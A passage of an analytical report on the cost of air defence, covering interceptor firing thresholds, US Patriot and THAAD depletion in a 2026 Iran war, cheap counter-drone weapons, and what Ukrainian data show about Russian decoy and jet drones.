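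The earlier rule for firing, $pkL > c$, avoids this mistake because it leaves out the attacker's costs. Under the rule, a crew fires only if the chance that the object is a weapon, times the chance of stopping it, times the damage it would do, exceeds the value of the interceptor. The attacker's costs matter to a government planning a long war, but knowing them doesn't help a crew under attack decide whether to fire.

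With $k = 0.8$, a $5,000 interceptor that protects a $1 million target is worth firing if there is even a 0.6 per cent chance that the object is armed. For a $4 million interceptor that protects a $100 million target, the chance must be at least 5 per cent.

The rule can also be written as $pL > c/k$, which means a crew should fire when the expected damage, $pL$, is greater than the average cost of a kill, $c/k$. For an AMRAAM with the same kill chance, the cost per kill is about $1.3 million. CSIS argues that it is better to use a $1 million air-to-air missile than to let a drone through, though not as a long-term solution. Under this rule, the shot is worth taking against a drone heading for a refinery or a crowded building, but not against one that could do only $500,000 of damage. If 40 per cent of the drones are decoys and the crew can't tell which, the possible damage has to exceed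 $2.1 million to justify firing.

No market puts a value on $L$, which includes the lives at risk, so somebody has to assign one. The value of $c$ is also hard to set because it often differs from the interceptor's purchase price. The government has already paid for the interceptor on the launcher, so the crew gives up the best other use of it before a replacement arrives by firing it now.

Suppose a battery has one Patriot interceptor left, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a ballistic missile attacking an equally valuable target before the next delivery. Keeping the interceptor is then worth $0.5 \times 0.8 \times \$100$ million, or $40 million, which is ten times its price. The crew should fire it now only if the chance that the object is a weapon is above 50 per cent, rather than 5 per cent. When the targets and kill chances are the same, the threshold equals the chance that the crew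 will need the interceptor later. With a full magazine and a delivery due in the morning, that chance is small, and the threshold returns to the 5 per cent set by the replacement cost.

In the summer of 2026, American commanders seem to have begun saving interceptors by not shooting down Iranian projectiles heading for unpopulated parts of US bases, according to an NBC News report cited in *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle* (Winkie and Cohen, 2026). In June 2025, an American Patriot unit had defended Al-Udeid air base in Qatar against ballistic missiles even though the base was mostly evacuated. The price of a Patriot interceptor changed little over that year, but the US had fewer of them left.

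### How many interceptors the Iran war used

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces fired many interceptors in the 39 days before a ceasefire on 8 April. The numbers are classified. The most detailed public estimates come from Cancian and Park at CSIS, who have revised them several times.

CSIS estimates pre-war stocks from the deliveries listed in budget documents. It assumes that a missile lasts 20 years, deducts 5 per cent for training and testing, and subtracts missiles that American forces fired in earlier campaigns or sent to Ukraine from their own stocks. It estimates wartime use by combining Pentagon figures with data from Gulf countries, the forces in the region and past patterns of use. The ranges are wide partly because it is unclear how much of the air defence America's partners provided. According to another CSIS study, *The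 Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, annual procurement data give a partial picture of buying trends but don't show the stock available at a given time, and delivery schedules come closer but still need caveats.

The April ranges appear in *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports the number of missiles left in July, and J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026) gives the shares from the 10 November update.

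| CSIS estimate | Patriots before the war | Patriots used | THAADs before the war | THAADs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 (45–61%) | 360 | 190–290 (53–81%) |
| July | 2,200–2,330 | About 65%, leaving 759–827 | 452 | 38–48%, leaving 234–278 |
| November | – | About two-thirds | – | About half |

Estimates of the pre-war Patriot stockpile are fairly consistent. AP's *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026) gives CSIS's figure as 2,330, with 1,030 left at the ceasefire, while Winkie and Cohen count about 2,200 of the two most modern types. Whichever estimate is used, between 33 and 38 per cent remained in July.

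The THAAD estimates changed much more. CSIS's April figures implied that 70 to 170 interceptors were left. By July, despite more fighting, the estimate had risen to at least 234. A likely reason is that the delivery records changed. In April, CSIS wrote that no new THAAD interceptors had arrived since August 2023 and that none were due until April 2027. A month later, Cancian and Park reported in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that newer budget documents showed earlier orders already arriving, apparently because the Pentagon had moved American deliveries ahead of those to allies. The July estimate of the pre-war total was 92 higher than April's.

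Two press figures for THAAD stocks match the two ends of the July range. Military Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) reported a 38 per cent fall, while Gulf News reported that the US might have fired as much as 48 per cent. Gulf News also cites CNN's sources as saying that nearly 80 per cent of THAADs had been used, which is close to the top of CSIS's April range but well above its later ones. Three sources told Winkie and Cohen in July that CSIS's new estimates were close to the government's own figures.

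The Russian news agency Interfax (2026) reports that the November update, Cancian and Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026), covers data up to 3 November and that US forces had used between a third and two-thirds of their key munitions. J News Network gives the same overall range. An automated reporter wrote its article, so the agreement with Interfax is reassuring, but Interfax doesn't give separate shares for Patriot and THAAD.

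In December the Egyptian site elbalad.news (2026) relayed a New York Times report that US forces had used more than 1,500 Patriot missiles and had fewer than 1,700 left. CSIS's July figures imply a similar number used but only about half as many left. Much of that gap could be because CSIS leaves out up to 400 older Patriot missiles and because new ones have arrived since the war began.

The Navy's missiles were less affected. Uncrowned Armory, a weak source, gives CSIS's April estimates of use as 130 to 250 SM-3s and 190 to 370 SM-6s. Cancian and Park later cited a CNN report that actual use was nearer the lower figures. The ships were mostly too far away, in the Arabian Sea and the eastern Mediterranean, while Iran fired mainly at the Gulf states.

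### Why the shortage will last

CSIS estimated in April that US forces used between 27 and 37 Patriot interceptors a day during the 39 days of fighting. Cancian and Park put production at about 650 a year, half of which go to the United States, so American deliveries average a little under one a day. An average day of fighting therefore used up at least a month of American deliveries. The number of THAAD interceptors used in the war equals two to three years of production at the current rate of 96 a year, even if allies received none.

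Lockheed Martin plans to raise its annual production of Patriots to 2,000 by 2030, and its annual capacity for THAADs to 400. In July, the US Army awarded the company a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriots. But as Cancian and Park point out, capacity is only an upper limit on production. The company must also obtain the parts, and according to Gulf News, solid rocket motors are the main constraint.

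CSIS estimated that about 52 months could pass between a budget request and the last delivery of a year's order. Manufacturers now take 36 months or more after a contract to deliver the first missile, and another 12 to complete the order. Cancian told the BBC, according to Military Times, that the missiles arriving in mid-2026 were paid for in 2023. He and Park expect SM-3 and SM-6 stocks to recover in early 2029, and the THAAD interceptors used in the war to be replaced by the end of that year. Replacing the Patriot missiles depends on an order of 3,203 that should start to arrive in May 2029.

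The war is only one cause of the shortage. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* also cites decades of small orders, an arms industry with little spare capacity, and a budget process that usually favours ships and aircraft over ammunition. American forces had already fired about 150 THAAD interceptors in the Twelve-Day War of June 2025. The United States and others have sent Ukraine about 600 Patriot interceptors, though not all came from American stocks, because some were newly made or supplied by Europe.

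### Did decoys cause the depletion?

CSIS says that, except in rare cases, the United States did not use very expensive interceptors such as Patriot or SM-6 against cheap drones, though the Gulf states may have done so in the first days. J News Network likewise reports CSIS's November finding that the Patriots were used against Iranian ballistic missiles. These findings don't support reading the figures as proof that cheap drones had exhausted the world's most expensive air defence.

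The number of missiles Iran fired is enough to explain the heavy use of interceptors, even without decoys. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. If the United States and its partners fired two interceptors at each, they would have needed about 1,000. Interceptor use then fell sharply because Iranian missile launches were down by 90 per cent after a week.

The elbalad.news account differs on this point, saying that Patriots were fired at both missiles and drones. It doesn't say how many were fired at each, and a few fired at drones would be compatible with CSIS's "rare cases". CSIS's April estimate doesn't count interceptors fired at decoys of any kind. The depletion is therefore evidence about the cost of stopping large numbers of real ballistic missiles, but it provides almost no evidence about how well decoys work.

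Longer replacement times for interceptors make future decoys more effective. An interceptor that takes three years to replace is worth more to the defence than one that can be replaced within a month. If a decoy draws a Patriot interceptor in 2027, the defence loses more than it would have lost in 2025.

Cancian and Park write in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the shortage may force the United States and its partners to take more risks. One such risk is firing fewer interceptors at each target. Cancian told AP that the share of weapons getting through "may not go up a lot, but it goes up a little". That may be optimistic for a defence that has to go from two shots per target to one. If each shot has an independent 0.8 chance of a kill, the chance that a target gets through rises from 4 to 20 per cent.

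### Interceptor drones

Cheap interceptors are the obvious counter to cheap drones. Ukraine reported that its interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about 4.2 sorties per kill. Each interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000, so even if every sortie used one up, a kill would have cost about $13,000 to $21,000.

Those are upper limits for the drones themselves, because an interceptor that doesn't find its target can sometimes land and fly again. They exclude the crews, radars and vehicles. If these added $2,000 to each sortie, which is only a guess, each kill would cost $21,000 to $29,000, still less than a $35,000 Shahed. Without the extra costs, a $5,000 interceptor breaks even with a Shahed if one sortie in seven succeeds.

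Interceptor costs do favour the attacker when the targets are decoys. For the price of one Shahed, Russia can launch 14 decoys at $2,500 each, and stopping all of them at the February rate would cost between $176,000 and $294,000. A higher hit rate would narrow the gap but not close it, because even the cheapest interceptor costs $3,000, more than the decoy. The gap is smaller for a $10,000 Gerbera, which would cost 1.3 to 2.1 times its price to stop at the February rate. To bring that ratio below 1, a $3,000 interceptor would need a kill in about every third sortie, and a $5,000 one would need a kill in more than half.

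Crews should usually fire anyway. By the rule above, an interceptor drone with the February success rate is worth sending whenever the expected damage exceeds $13,000 to $21,000. For a target worth $1 million, that means a 1 to 2 per cent chance that the object is armed, so ignoring a drone makes sense only if a classifier puts the probability that it is unarmed above about 98 to 99 per cent.

If interceptors are cheap enough, destroying every object can cost less than following the classifier. In the earlier example of a raid with 20 weapons and 40 decoys, the classifier at its middle setting flags 23 objects and misses one weapon. Suppose each weapon that gets through does $10 million of damage and a kill costs $17,000. Destroying all 60 objects costs about $1 million. Destroying only the flagged ones costs $0.4 million, plus $10 million in damage from the missed weapon. With AMRAAMs at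 $1.3 million per kill, following the classifier costs less, at about $40 million including the damage, compared with $77 million for destroying everything.

The weakness of this plan is the number of sorties it needs. At the February rate, destroying 60 objects takes about 250 sorties, compared with about 97 for the 23 flagged ones. Ukraine averaged 225 sorties a day that month across the whole country. Interceptor drones would have needed about 1,700 sorties to destroy the 404 drones in the 19 November raid without help from other defences. Other defences did help, and capacity may have grown greatly by then, but each sortie still needs a crew in the right place with a drone fast enough to catch the target. Jet-powered drones are much harder to catch. When interceptors are cheap, the scarce resource is the crew's time, so $c$ should account for the other targets that crew could have stopped.

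The United States has been slower to build cheap defences. In its April study, CSIS lists two interceptor drones, the Coyote and the Roadrunner, and a guided rocket called APKWS, but says there were not enough cheap interceptors in the Iran war. American and Gulf forces therefore also used air-to-air missiles and guns on helicopters and aircraft. Even a Coyote costs around $100,000 by press estimates, about three times the price of a Shahed, and Cancian and Park themselves wrote in May that alternative counter-drone systems are expensive.

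Defenders can improve with the weapons they already have. In the campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, the US Navy fired hundreds of SM-2, SM-3 and SM-6 missiles. *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* reports that the Navy used fewer of these missiles as crews got better at stopping Houthi drones and missiles with cheaper weapons. A cost-exchange ratio from the first weeks of a war may therefore not hold for the rest of it.

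### Guns, lasers and microwave weapons

Guns are among the cheapest weapons against drones that come within range. A burst from a truck-mounted machine gun can cost less than the simplest decoy. But the gun's range is short, so a country needs many guns or good warning of where the drones will pass. CSIS says that C-RAM, a radar-controlled rapid-fire gun, protects specific places very well but is of limited use in populated areas because its projectiles fall back to the ground.

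The British Ministry of Defence has put the cost of a shot from its DragonFire laser at less than £10, or about $13, which would give a ratio of around 0.005 even against a $2,500 decoy. This excludes the price of the laser itself. If a laser cost $10 million and destroyed 500 drones in its lifetime, the purchase alone would add $20,000 per kill, about as much as the upper estimate for interceptor drones. If it destroyed only 50, the purchase would add $200,000 per kill. A laser is therefore a better buy where drones attack every week than where they may never attack.

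A laser has an effectively unlimited magazine and each shot costs almost nothing, but it can engage only one drone at a time. It also needs a clear line of sight, and rain, fog, dust and smoke weaken its beam. Suppose the beam must stay on a drone for five seconds to damage it, turning to the next drone takes two seconds, and the laser can reach 3 kilometres. Drones approaching together at 50 metres per second would be in range for one minute, long enough for the laser to engage eight. A group of eight decoys followed closely by one weapon would therefore saturate it.

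High-power microwave weapons have a wide beam that can disrupt the electronics of several drones at once. The British Ministry of Defence reported that by 2025 soldiers had defeated more than 100 drones in trials of one such weapon, at about 10 pence a shot. If a pulse disables everything in the beam, the crew doesn't have to pick out the armed drones first. But the range is usually short, often around a kilometre, which a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers in 20 seconds. The effect also depends on how well the drone's electronics are protected, and the beam can disrupt friendly equipment too. Trials against small drones don't show that the weapon would stop a large attack drone, which may keep gliding towards its target after its electronics fail.

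These cheaper weapons can't replace Patriot or THAAD against ballistic missiles, and CSIS sees no good alternative. Using them against drones saves Patriots but doesn't make ballistic missiles any cheaper to stop. If a ballistic missile releases one decoy that THAAD operators can't distinguish from the warhead, they may have to fire a second interceptor, which costs about $12 million. The production line currently delivers eight THAAD interceptors a month.

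## What have decoys achieved in the war in Ukraine?

Decoys made up roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the long-range drones that Russia launched at Ukraine between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. They used up some of the defenders' time and ammunition. But it is much harder to show that they helped armed drones and missiles get through, because the published counts mix decoys with weapons and Russia changed several other things about its raids during the same period.

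### Launches and decoys since 2024

Russia began flying Gerberas in the summer of 2024, and the Parody followed within months. In the year to October 2025, monthly launches of all long-range drones rose from about 1,900 to 5,300, according to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025). In 2022 a typical large raid involved about 100 drones and missiles and came roughly once a month. By 2025 the average was nearly 370, and large raids came every eight days (Jensen and Atalan, *Russia's Massed Strikes*, 2025).

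The most detailed monthly series comes from the Ukraine Air War Monitor, a newsletter that the analyst Marcus Welsch produces with Kyiv Dialogue (a civil-society platform) and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (a German political foundation). He takes his drone figures from Ukrainian Air Force reports. The table uses his series up to July 2026, except for the September 2025 interception rate, which AFP took from the same reports (Arab News' *Russia upped drone, missile strikes on Ukraine in September, analysis shows*). The last four rows come from OBOZ.UA's *Росія намагається протиснути Київ каталізацією терору* (2026), an analysis by the Ukrainian news site and the group Information Resistance.

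| Month | Drones launched | Decoy share | Reported as stopped | Not stopped | Armed drones stopped, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5,635 | 40–50% | 87% | about 730 | 74–78% |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 40% | 80% | 1,077 | 66% |
| November 2025 | 5,444 | 38% | 84% | 884 | 74% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 38–40% | 81% | 987 | 68–69% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 34% | 89% | 722 | 83% |
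| May 2026 | 7,503 | 30–40% | 91.5% | 634 | 86–88% |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | – | 90% | 571 | – |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | – | 87% | about 640 | – |
| August 2026 | 5,004 | – | 86% | 697 | – |
| September 2026 | 6,438 | – | 87% | 863 | – |
| October 2026 | 6,076 | – | 87% | 782 | – |
| November 2026 | 5,990 | – | 87% | 808 | – |

Small changes between July and August 2026 mean little, because the two series differ. For May 2026, OBOZ.UA lists 8,150 launches and Welsch lists 7,503. For July, OBOZ.UA lists 4,515 and Welsch lists 4,861.

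The Air Force said that Shaheds made up 50 to 60 per cent of the drones in September 2025, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation reported. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor* put the decoy share at about 40 per cent in October (*Vol. X*, 2025) and 38 per cent in November (*Vol. XI*). For December, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation gave 38 per cent, while Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) counted 3,065 strike drones among 5,131 drones, which leaves 40 per cent as decoys. The April figure is based on the 4,335 strike drones in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). The range for May is an estimate by the analyst Clément Molin (Militarnyi's *OSINT*, 2026).

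Earlier estimates of the decoy share were higher and much less certain. In *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin inferred from production rates that only about a third of the drones launched each day were Shahed 136s, but called the number "extremely uncertain". Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) put decoys at 35 to 40 per cent of large raids and reported that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. The Ukrainian outlet Texty counted at least 57,549 long-range drones of all kinds launched by Russia from January to October, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), which is well short of the planned total of 110,000. Still, Russia presumably plans to build so many decoys because it believes they help.

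All these shares depend on correct labelling of the drones. A Gerbera mistaken for a Shahed is counted as a strike drone unless somebody checks the wreckage, so convincing decoys make the decoy share look smaller than it is. Counting every Gerbera as a decoy has the opposite effect, because some are armed.

### What the Air Force counts as stopped

The Air Force's figures are initial estimates of what it detected, sometimes released while drones are still in the air. They exclude drones that no sensor picked up from both the number launched and the number that got through.

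In late 2024 and early 2025, the Air Force reported many drones as "lost from radar", usually adding that they had caused no damage. The phrase means only that radar had stopped tracking the drone. The drone may have crashed or run out of fuel, a jammer may have sent it off course, or it may have flown on below the radar's horizon.

If a weapon causes no damage, that is at least some evidence that the defence or a fault stopped it, but an unarmed decoy usually causes no damage whatever happens to it. On the night of 22–23 February 2025, Ukraine's Air Force reported 267 drones. It said that it shot down 138 and that another 119, all decoys, disappeared from radar. The interception rate was 52 per cent counting only the drones shot down, and 96 per cent if the lost decoys are included.

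Later headline figures were usually for drones "shot down or suppressed", where suppression means electronic jamming. In October 2025, 4,242 of 5,312 drones, or about 80 per cent, fell into this category, by ABC News' count of Air Force data (Espreso (2025)). CSIS figures for drones shot down are much lower, at about 64 per cent for 2025 and 68 per cent for 2024, according to Eurocom's *Sky News* (2025), a Bulgarian summary of a British report. Most of the gap is probably drones that jammers diverted or that radars lost.

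Counting decoys as interceptions can raise the reported interception rate considerably. The last column of the table gives the lowest rate for armed drones that fits the other figures, assuming that every decoy was counted as intercepted and every drone that got through was armed. In December 2025 that rate was 68 or 69 per cent, compared with the reported 81. If decoys got through as often as armed drones, the rate for armed drones was also 81 per cent.

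Some evidence from October 2025 points towards the lower end. Welsch counted 979 places that drones struck that month, almost as many as the 1,077 drones that got through. If decoys had got through as often as armed drones, about 430 of the 1,077 would have been decoys, leaving about 650 armed drones to hit 979 places. Falling wreckage, or missile strikes miscounted as drone strikes, could account for some of the 979.

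The figures for November 2025 suggest the opposite. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed 2,939 Shaheds that month, listed separately from other drones (Censor.NET's *Over 9,700 missiles and UAVs destroyed by air defence forces in November* (2025)). The Monitor's decoy share implies about 3,375 armed drones, which would mean that 87 per cent of them were destroyed, slightly more than the rate for all drones. However, the two counts may not cover the same drones.

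Published counts for October 2026 are hard to compare. Ukraine's General Staff reported that its forces stopped 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones, or 75 per cent, excluding decoys (UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026)). OBOZ.UA's rate of 87 per cent for the same month includes decoys, which seems to show how much they inflate the rate. But OBOZ.UA counted only 6,076 launches of all types, fewer than the General Staff's count of Shaheds alone. The Air Force's monthly tally was higher than either, with 7,143 Shaheds and decoys destroyed, according to UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026). The three sources may count drones used near the front differently. The Air Force tally also combines ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodies in one figure, so it is less useful for studying decoys than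 the one from November 2025.

All of these figures come originally from Ukraine, which has reasons both to reassure its citizens and to show its allies that it needs help. Independent analysts can check the figures for consistency, but they have no radar network of their own over the country to verify them.

### Did decoys let more weapons through in 2025?

Russian drones got through Ukraine's defences more often as 2025 went on, which may suggest that decoys were working. Ukraine stopped more than 90 per cent of Russian drones at the start of the year and just under 80 per cent in October. Jensen and Atalan similarly put the share of Shaheds getting through at nearly 20 per cent, up from less than 10.

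Yet the share of decoys seems to have fallen over that period. Suppose that two-thirds of the drones were decoys at the start of the year, that the Air Force counted all of them as stopped, and that it stopped 70 per cent of the armed ones. The reported rate would be 90 per cent. If the decoy share then fell to 40 per cent and the Air Force still stopped 70 per cent of armed drones, the reported rate would drop to 82 per cent. Most of the decline could therefore have come from Russia sending fewer decoys and more weapons in each raid. The two-thirds is a rough figure that treats every drone other than a Shahed 136 as a decoy, so this explanation is only a possibility, but it means that the fall in the reported rate is not by itself evidence that decoys worked.

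Russia also changed its tactics. Jensen and Atalan attribute the higher hit rate to overlapping flight paths and staggered waves, which spread the defenders thin and used up interceptors faster, and to newer drones that flew higher and exploited gaps in radar coverage. Many drones also flew too high for truck-mounted guns to reach. Decoys may have made the waves larger, but Jensen and Atalan don't try to separate the effect of decoys from that of the other changes.

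The most specific claim about decoys in this period comes from Texty, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025). Texty said that Parodies produced false radar signatures that made them look like large transport aircraft, and that radar-guided guns sometimes fired 30 to 40 programmable shells at a single drone without hitting it. At about $9,000 a shell, that is $270,000 to $360,000, which would be a very good result for a plywood decoy. But Texty doesn't say how often this happened or whether an armed drone got past the gun in the meantime, so the claim is better evidence that decoys made defenders waste ammunition than that they helped more armed drones get through.

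### Larger raids and the improvement of spring 2026

Ukraine stopped between 93 and 96 per cent of the drones in the major attacks of 15 June, 2 July and 6 July 2026, compared with 90 per cent over the whole of June (Welsch 2026, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*). If decoys were saturating the defence, it should have stopped a smaller share in the largest raids. A month earlier, Welsch had concluded that Russia's saturation strategy was no more successful than smaller attacks spread over the regions (*Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*).

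The comparison is not entirely fair, because most of the large raids were aimed at Kyiv, which has better defences than a town near the front. Large raids would also have a higher reported rate if they contained more decoys than small ones. Even at a high rate, many drones can get through. At 95 per cent, 30 drones from a raid of 600 get through, compared with 12 from a raid of 100 at 88 per cent. Even so, the reported rates are hard to reconcile with a defence that regularly ran out of capacity against drones.

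The trend that spring is also hard to explain if decoys were having a large effect. Russia launched 42 per cent more drones in May 2026 than in October 2025, but the number that got through fell from 1,077 to 634, and the number of places struck from 979 to 458. Ukraine's defences were improving faster than Russia could increase its launches. Welsch credits better coordination and new interceptor drones, which by then accounted for about a third of all drones brought down, according to taz's *Drohnenabwehr der Ukraine*.

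Russia achieved fewer hits even though it kept sending decoys. The estimated shares imply about 2,100 decoys in October and between 2,250 and 3,000 in May. Over the same months, the lowest possible interception rate for armed drones rose from 66 to at least 86 per cent, so the improvement can't be an effect of counting more decoys as interceptions. Even so, Ukraine might have stopped more armed drones if its interceptor crews had not also been chasing Gerbera decoys.

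Welsch also found that the share of drones that hit nothing, among those that got through, rose from 2 per cent in autumn to 25 per cent the following May. He treats this as a loss of accuracy, but some of those drones may have been decoys carrying no explosives.

### Jet-powered drones

Interception rates stopped improving in June. The Shahed Tracker project, which also uses Air Force reports, calculated rates of 92 per cent in May, 90 in June, 87 in July and 83 in August. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch, Sep 3–7, 2026* (2026) links the decline to jet-powered drones, which were replacing the propeller-driven ones that Ukraine had learned to stop.

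A jet drone gives the defence much less time. Mölling, in *Angriffswellen mit Jetdrohnen*, points out that a drone covers 50 kilometres in 15 minutes at 200 km/h and in six minutes at 500 km/h. Many interceptor drones can't catch a jet drone, so Ukraine has to use fighter aircraft and surface-to-air missiles that it also needs against cruise missiles. Estimates of jet drones' speed vary. Mölling cites Ukrainian figures of 300 to 600 km/h for the Geran-3, while Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, gives more than 800 km/h for the newest models.

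The General Staff's figures for 22–28 November 2026 make it possible to estimate how much the jets matter. Ukraine stopped 871 of 1,126 jet drones, or 77.4 per cent, but 91 per cent of the ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodies together (UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*). Suppose those two rates had applied all summer, and only the mix of drones had changed. By Texty's count, Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the Air Force's spokesman, Yuriy Ihnat, gave more than 2,800 for August (Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026)). The overall rates would then have been:

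| Month in 2026 | Jet drones as share of launches | Rate expected from the mix | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 6% | 90% | 90–92% |
| July | 31% | 87% | 87–90% |
| August | 56% | 83% | 83–86% |

The close match is partly luck. Janes (2026) put the jet share in June at about 15 per cent, which would lower the expected rate for that month to 89 per cent. Ukraine was also worse at stopping jets in October, when the General Staff reported stopping 66 per cent of them, so a constant rate is unrealistic. But a change in propulsion can explain a decline of roughly this size even if decoys did not become more effective. Decoys may still have made the defence's task harder throughout.

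Jet drones are fast weapons that can also act as decoys. A group of them draws fighters away from cruise missiles and gives every crew less time, and each drone that gets through can destroy something. Ukraine's success rate against cruise missiles fell from 79 per cent in June to 68 per cent in July, while Russia tripled its launches from 82 to 253 (Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*). The larger number of missiles and the competition for fighters may both have contributed to the fall.

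Weather is another possible cause. An interceptor drone's operator has to see the target through a camera, and Moskalenko warns that low cloud, fog and rain make this much harder. A winter drop in interceptions would therefore be weak evidence about decoys unless the analysis allowed for the weather.

### Ballistic missiles and the Patriot shortage

On the night of 5–6 July 2026, Russia launched 23 Iskander-M ballistic missiles and six high-speed Zircon and Oniks anti-ship missiles at Ukraine, which intercepted none of them. Ukraine had previously stopped about a third of the ballistic missiles in large attacks, and sometimes more, according to a Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times' *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*. If each Iskander had independently had a one-in-three chance of being intercepted, the probability of all 23 getting through would have been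 about one in 11,000, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

In such raids, Russia usually sends drones and cruise missiles first, to saturate the defence and distract radar operators, and then a dozen or more Iskander ballistic missiles. This sequence could in principle explain why the ballistic missiles got through. But in the major attacks that summer, including the one on 6 July, Ukraine stopped 93 to 96 per cent of the drones and 95 to 100 per cent of the cruise missiles. If the drones had overwhelmed the whole defence, it should have missed more cruise missiles too. The drones might still have overloaded the few batteries able to stop ballistic missiles, but no public account of that night describes this.

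A shortage of interceptors is a more likely explanation for Ukraine's falling success rate against ballistic missiles. Ukraine relies mainly on Patriot missiles to stop them, and it keeps the size of its stocks secret. Bloomberg compared Air Force figures with the dates on which President Zelensky announced Patriot deliveries, and found that interceptions of Iskanders broadly improved when deliveries arrived. From one large raid to the next, the success rate against ballistic missiles fell from 44 per cent on 15 June to 17 per cent on 2 July and then to zero, as one would expect if Ukraine were using up its interceptors without resupply. Welsch reached the same conclusion.

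The monthly figures show how much the rate moves:

| Month | Ballistic missiles launched | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 108 | about 15% |
| May 2026 | 92 | 26% |
| June 2026 | 94 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 123 | 28% |

Ukraine stopped about 34 of July's 123 missiles, or 28 per cent. Excluding the 23 Iskanders of 6 July, it stopped roughly a third. The collapse was therefore temporary, which again suggests a supply problem rather than a new Russian technique that the defence couldn't counter.

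The match with deliveries is only a correlation. Announcements don't show how many missiles arrived or when a battery received them. Bloomberg also notes that Russia had been increasing the number of Iskanders per raid for three months, which would lower the interception rate even with a constant supply of Patriots. The shortage also can't explain every low rate. Daily Sabah (2025), citing the Monitor, reported a rate of about 15 per cent for October 2025, months before the Iran war used up so many Patriots. Welsch writes that analysts long blamed the low rates on changes to the missiles' flight paths, and that Russia has since made their final approach steeper, which makes them harder to stop.

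The shortage continued into the autumn. Ihnat said that a constant lack of the newest Patriot interceptors was making ballistic missiles harder to stop, and that the Patriot missiles fired in the Iran war could have lasted Ukraine several years (Channel 24's *Знешкодили майже 5 тисяч безпілотників* (2026)). He speaks for a force that is asking for more interceptors, but Western estimates of the stocks used in that war support his general point.

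Decoy drones are more likely to add to the shortage indirectly than by drawing Patriot fire themselves. None of these accounts reports that Ukraine has fired Patriots at decoys on any scale, and it has strong reasons not to. But drones of any type can occupy Ukraine's fighters and other surface-to-air missiles, leaving Patriot crews to intercept cruise missiles that those defences would otherwise have stopped. The number of interceptors Ukraine has used this way is not public.

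### Ukraine's decoys against Russian air defence

Ukraine also uses decoys, but there is much less public evidence about them than about Russia's. In May 2023, photographs from occupied Luhansk showed wreckage of an ADM-160 MALD, a small American air-launched decoy that imitates an aircraft on radar. Ukraine began firing British Storm Shadow cruise missiles that same month, and the decoy was presumably meant to draw Russian fire away from them. The wreckage shows that Ukraine used the decoy, but not whether a Russian battery fired at it or whether it helped a cruise missile get through. Ukrainian drone crews have also said that they mix unarmed drones into their long-range raids, but this claim comes only from one side in the war. Ukraine does not publish a monthly decoy share to compare with Russia's.

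Russia's figures don't show what Ukrainian decoys have achieved. Its Defence Ministry claims to have destroyed more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones in the first 11 months of 2026, including 1,441 on the night of 17 November (Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026)). By Kommersant's count of the ministry's reports, the daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to 537 in November. The reports give only drones destroyed, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from them, and they don't separate decoys from weapons. If a third of the drones were decoys, the total would include about 81,000 weapons, but there is no public basis for choosing a third rather than a tenth or a half.

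Welsch has documented more than 1,500 successful Ukrainian strikes on Russia and occupied territory since 2023. He attributes them to the growing range of Ukraine's weapons, better technology, and continual attacks on Russian air defences, and does not list decoys among the causes. He also says that Russia has to use modern, expensive interceptors against large numbers of incoming drones, and mentions signs that its stocks of S-300 missiles are falling. Decoys could contribute to this depletion, but armed drones in such numbers would have the same effect.

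### Whether a learned classifier was deceived

None of these sources documents a Russian or Ukrainian decoy fooling a learned classifier. Texty's account of the Parody, which concerns radar-guided guns, comes closest to a technical description of deception. Texty doesn't say whether the crew, a fixed rule or a trained model classified the decoy as a larger aircraft.

Jensen and Atalan write that Ukraine has demonstrated "AI-enabled anti-aircraft fire". They suggest building on it with better ammunition, but don't say whether the AI only helps to aim the gun or also distinguishes Shaheds from Gerberas.

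Descriptions of Ukrainian crews at work suggest that much of the sorting still relies on people and simple measurements. A taz reporter watched trainee interceptor pilots use a map that combined live data from dozens of radar teams. White arrows marked everything the radars had found, including birds and clouds. The Air Force identified hostile drones by their size, speed and altitude and turned their arrows red. A person could judge these measurements by eye and a fixed rule could check them, but a trained model could also use them, and the article doesn't say which method the Air Force used. A Gerbera flying among Shaheds could easily meet all three criteria and be marked red.

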